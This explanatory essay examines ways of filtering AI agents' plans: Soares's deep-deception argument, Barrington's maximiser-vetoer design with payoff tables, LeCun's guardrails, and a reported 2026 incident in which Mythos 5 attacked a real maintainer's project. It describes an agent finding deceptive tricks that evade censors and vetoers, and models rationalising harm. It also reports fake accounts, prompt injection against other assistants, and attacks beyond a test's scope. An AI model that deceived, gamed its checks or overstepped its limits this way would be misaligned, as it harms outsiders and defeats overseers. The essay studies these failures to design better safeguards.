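If filters fail because they only work on the output, developers might try to delete bad thoughts inside the network. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2023 essay, *Deep Deceptiveness*, that this could fail even if the deletion worked perfectly. He imagines an AI working on a hard laboratory problem, with an internal censor that removes any deceptive thought. The AI keeps looking for ways to make progress and eventually finds one that the censor doesn't recognise as deceptive.

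The same thing could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose any thought of giving a supplier a false belief disappears as soon as it forms, but the agent is still good at finding out what works:

1. It goes through old correspondence and finds that suppliers cut their prices more often after they receive certain documents.
2. It turns this into a puzzle of points and arrows. Each point is a stage of the negotiation, each arrow is a document it could send, and the task is to find the path to the lowest price.
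3. The best path is to send a price-comparison form with "$46" as a sample figure, then ask for a discount the next day.
4. It sends the form and asks.

The supplier mistakes the sample figure for a rival's quote and lowers the price. Sending a form and asking for a discount are each harmless. The agent never thought about what the supplier would believe, so the censor had nothing to delete.

Deception is useful because of facts about the world. For example, suppliers lower their prices when they think a rival is cheaper. An agent that is good at learning how suppliers behave will tend to find plans that exploit this, whether or not it ever describes them to itself as deception.

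A symbolic filter is less vulnerable because its rule applies to an action's effects. If the world model lists "the supplier believes a rival charges $46" among the effects of sending the form, every plan that sends the form breaks the rule, no matter how the planner came up with it. If the world model omits that effect, the filter fails too, but a designer can find the omission by reading the action's description.

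Developers could instead train the agent to believe that deception never works. Barrington discusses a similar idea, training an AI to believe something false about whose lives are most valuable so that it never aims to replace humanity with happier beings. A capable agent may find evidence against the false belief and drop it. If developers make the belief too firm to drop, the agent will draw other false conclusions from it. For example, a purchasing agent convinced that suppliers ignore rivals' prices would stop mentioning real quotes as well as fake ones.

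### Could the test cover workarounds too?

One reply to Soares is that the censor could also apply to the search for workarounds. The agent would then treat "find something that works like a lie but doesn't count as one" as deceptive and avoid it. It would still know that lies get discounts. But it would use its intelligence to stay honest, so before sending the form it would ask why the form works, as a decent human buyer probably would.

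But the agent in the example was looking for whatever lowers the price, which is its job, and not for a workaround. A test broad enough to stop that search would also stop most negotiation. Narrowing the test to searches that involve other people's beliefs would make it miss the puzzle of points and arrows.

Defenders of Soares's view also point out that answering "why does this work?" takes as much understanding of suppliers as the agent has. A test that developers fix once during training will fall behind as the agent improves. To keep up, the agent would have to use its full ability to answer the question every time. Developers who achieved this would have given the agent honesty as a goal, and nobody knows how to reliably give an advanced AI any particular goal.

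The optimists answer that honesty may be an easy goal to learn, perhaps simpler than many goals about the outside world, so careful early training might instil it. They add that people often bend rules and most institutions still function.

It's hard to say who is right. *Deep Deceptiveness* is a story, so it can show that a censor might fail without any intention to evade it, but not how often this would happen. The reply seems plausible for an agent that has learned to value honesty. But plan filters were attractive because they would protect the supplier even from an agent that didn't care about the supplier, and the reply loses that advantage.

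### A maximiser and a vetoer

Barrington suggests a two-network design that does not depend on the planner's values. The maximiser learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, and nothing restricts what it computes. But it can affect the world only through the vetoer, which has learned to recognise unacceptable risks and does not carry out proposals that involve them. Barrington says that Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar arrangement successfully in limited settings in 2021.

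Barrington expects the maximiser to learn which acts the vetoer blocks and to come to assign them no value, since a blocked act earns nothing.

Critics would say that the maximiser also learns what the vetoer misses. Suppose a completed order earns 1,000 points plus one for each dollar saved, and a vetoed order earns nothing:

| Plan | Points if it goes through | Chance of getting past the vetoer | Average points |
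|---|---|---|---|
| Honest order | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Invented quote | 1,400 | 0% | 0 |
| Form with a sample figure | 1,400 | 80% | 1,120 |

Barrington is right that the maximiser learns not to use the invented quote, but it also learns to send the form. Its training teaches it to avoid vetoes, which is the same as avoiding harm only if the vetoer never accepts a harmful plan. With these numbers, any trick that gets past the vetoer more than 71% of the time beats the honest order.

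If the agent can try again after a veto, much weaker tricks become worthwhile. Take one that gets through only 10% of the time, and suppose the agent falls back on the honest order when it fails. The average is then

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,040

so it pays to try the trick first. Charging the maximiser 45 points for each veto would remove this advantage. It would do nothing about a trick that the vetoer never catches.

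Barrington partly anticipates the problem. He says elsewhere in the paper that an AI with duties will be motivated to find loopholes in them, so developers must specify the duties precisely and train them into the AI properly. He also notes that a network usually learns about risk from how often things go wrong, so the vetoer may need to learn those frequencies before it can recognise a risk. That could take a lot of data, since 100 orders with a 0.9% risk each would often include no example of harm.

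The separation is still worth having because it guarantees that every action passes through one checkpoint, where a designer can put a symbolic rule in place of a neural network or alongside one. The maximiser would then have to look for gaps in a rule that people can read and repair.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, wants the rules to be part of what the planner optimises. In a January interview in Davos, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he argued that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, because its training covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts it might receive. His "objective-driven" systems would instead receive specific objectives, with guardrails that apply at inference time, whenever the system plans. In remarks that Brown University (2026) published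 in April, he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous.

LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss how the planning would work. One network, the encoder, turns what the system observes into an abstract representation. Another predicts how the representation will change if the system takes a given action. To plan, the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is the one it was asked for. With guardrails included, the planner would look for the actions that minimise

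T(zₙ) + λ₁G₁(z₁ … zₙ) + λ₂G₂(z₁ … zₙ) + …

Here z₁ to zₙ are the predicted representations after each action. T measures how far zₙ is from the goal, each G measures how badly the plan breaks one rule, and each λ sets that rule's weight.

With finite weights, the guardrails are penalties like the $1,000 charge for lying, so a big enough gain in T can outweigh them. The planner could make them hard constraints by rejecting every plan for which any G is above zero.

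This design has an advantage over a language model with safety training because the planner applies the guardrail to every plan, including plans for situations that never came up in training. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun believes such systems would be safe by construction, with a risk comparable to that of air travel.

The main objection is that the guardrail's concepts may not match the ones people had in mind. G has to be a function of z, a long list of numbers that the encoder learned to produce. None of these numbers is labelled "the other customer's order", whereas the fluents in a symbolic world model have names, though the names can be misleading. The designer would probably have to train G on examples of harmful and harmless plans. If the other customer complained in every harmful example, G may have learned to detect complaints, and it would then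 approve a theft that the customer never notices.

Testing G on ordinary plans would give limited reassurance, because the search favours plans for which G is wrongly low. The same selection effect turned a 0.1% miss rate into a 63% chance of harm. Barrington's maximiser finds the vetoer's mistakes during training, whereas LeCun's planner could find new mistakes in G every time it plans.

The representation may also leave out what the rule is about. In LeCun and Manyika's discussion, this kind of network is supposed to discard whatever it can't predict. LeCun's example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. Ignoring the positions makes prediction possible, but nobody could state a rule about one molecule in terms of pressure and temperature. A supplier's telephone promise to a hospital may be a similar detail. LeCun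 also expects such systems to have several levels, with the higher ones discarding more to predict further ahead. If "negotiate with the supplier" is a single step at the top level, a guardrail against false quotes has to operate at a lower level, where the system chooses the words.

LeCun's encoder, however, is also supposed to keep as much information as it can while still allowing predictions, so it should retain information about harms that follow predictably from an action. He also wants future systems to estimate how reliable each prediction is, and a filter could use that estimate to reject plans with uncertain consequences. But LeCun thinks a system that is unsure what an action will do should take it and learn from the result, as babies do when they drop toys from a highchair. For a purchasing agent dealing with a real supplier, the guardrail would have to block such experiments.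 Barrington thinks an absolute ban on trying extremely harmful acts would hinder a learning system very little, since such acts are hardly ever the best ones.

### A model that attacked a stranger's project

Several AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. LeCun told Fortune that the attacks did not concern him (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

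That diagnosis only partly fits one of these incidents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed a hacking exercise that it had run 122 times with several models, and found that in ten runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

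Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Finally, they either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer.

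With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it attacked or prepared to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. That is alarming, and it doesn't fit LeCun's claim that the agents simply did as they were told. But the order did stop most of the attacks. The facts in the other additions had stopped none, even though the model could have worked out from them that it shouldn't attack.

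Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the mismatch. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for answering no. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues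 catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. They suspect that training rewarded such conclusions, but say their evidence is indirect.

As in Soares's story, a check that should have stopped the agent kept returning the convenient answer. But Mythos 5 planned its attack openly, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have found the plan. The monitor might still have missed the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which concluded that the company's monitor would probably have missed that incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

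### Can a model's own judgement serve as the filter?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which offered a chance to attack an outsider. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
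| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attempt the attack because it looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same judgement might have attempted it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

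The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, so their judgement may have become a usable filter. But they also suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A filter that works mainly when the model thinks someone is testing it would be little use to a purchasing firm.

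Since the models often gave the right answer when asked, a designer might have a program pause the agent before each irreversible step and put the question to a separate copy of the model. That would probably have blocked many of the simulated attacks. It might well have failed in the real incident, because the agent's notes described real people as simulated, and a copy that relied on those notes would start from the same mistake. The checker needs facts from another source, just as the lunar rover's executor accepted measurements and ignored the language model's output about the base.

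An agent could also try to manipulate the checker. Besides the fake accounts, Mythos 5 tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the attacker's instructions. A language-model vetoer could be attacked the same way, because it reads the actions the agent proposes.

A rule on observable actions can be applied without deciding who is real. "Submit code only to the projects on this list" would have blocked the attack whatever Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer, and a short program outside the model could have enforced it. To that extent, LeCun is right about the sandboxes. Järviniemi and colleagues also call for test environments that prevent harm even when a model attempts it. A short list of permitted targets can work for a hacking exercise, but a purchasing agent has to write to strangers to do its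 job, and a list of permitted addresses does not limit what it tells them.
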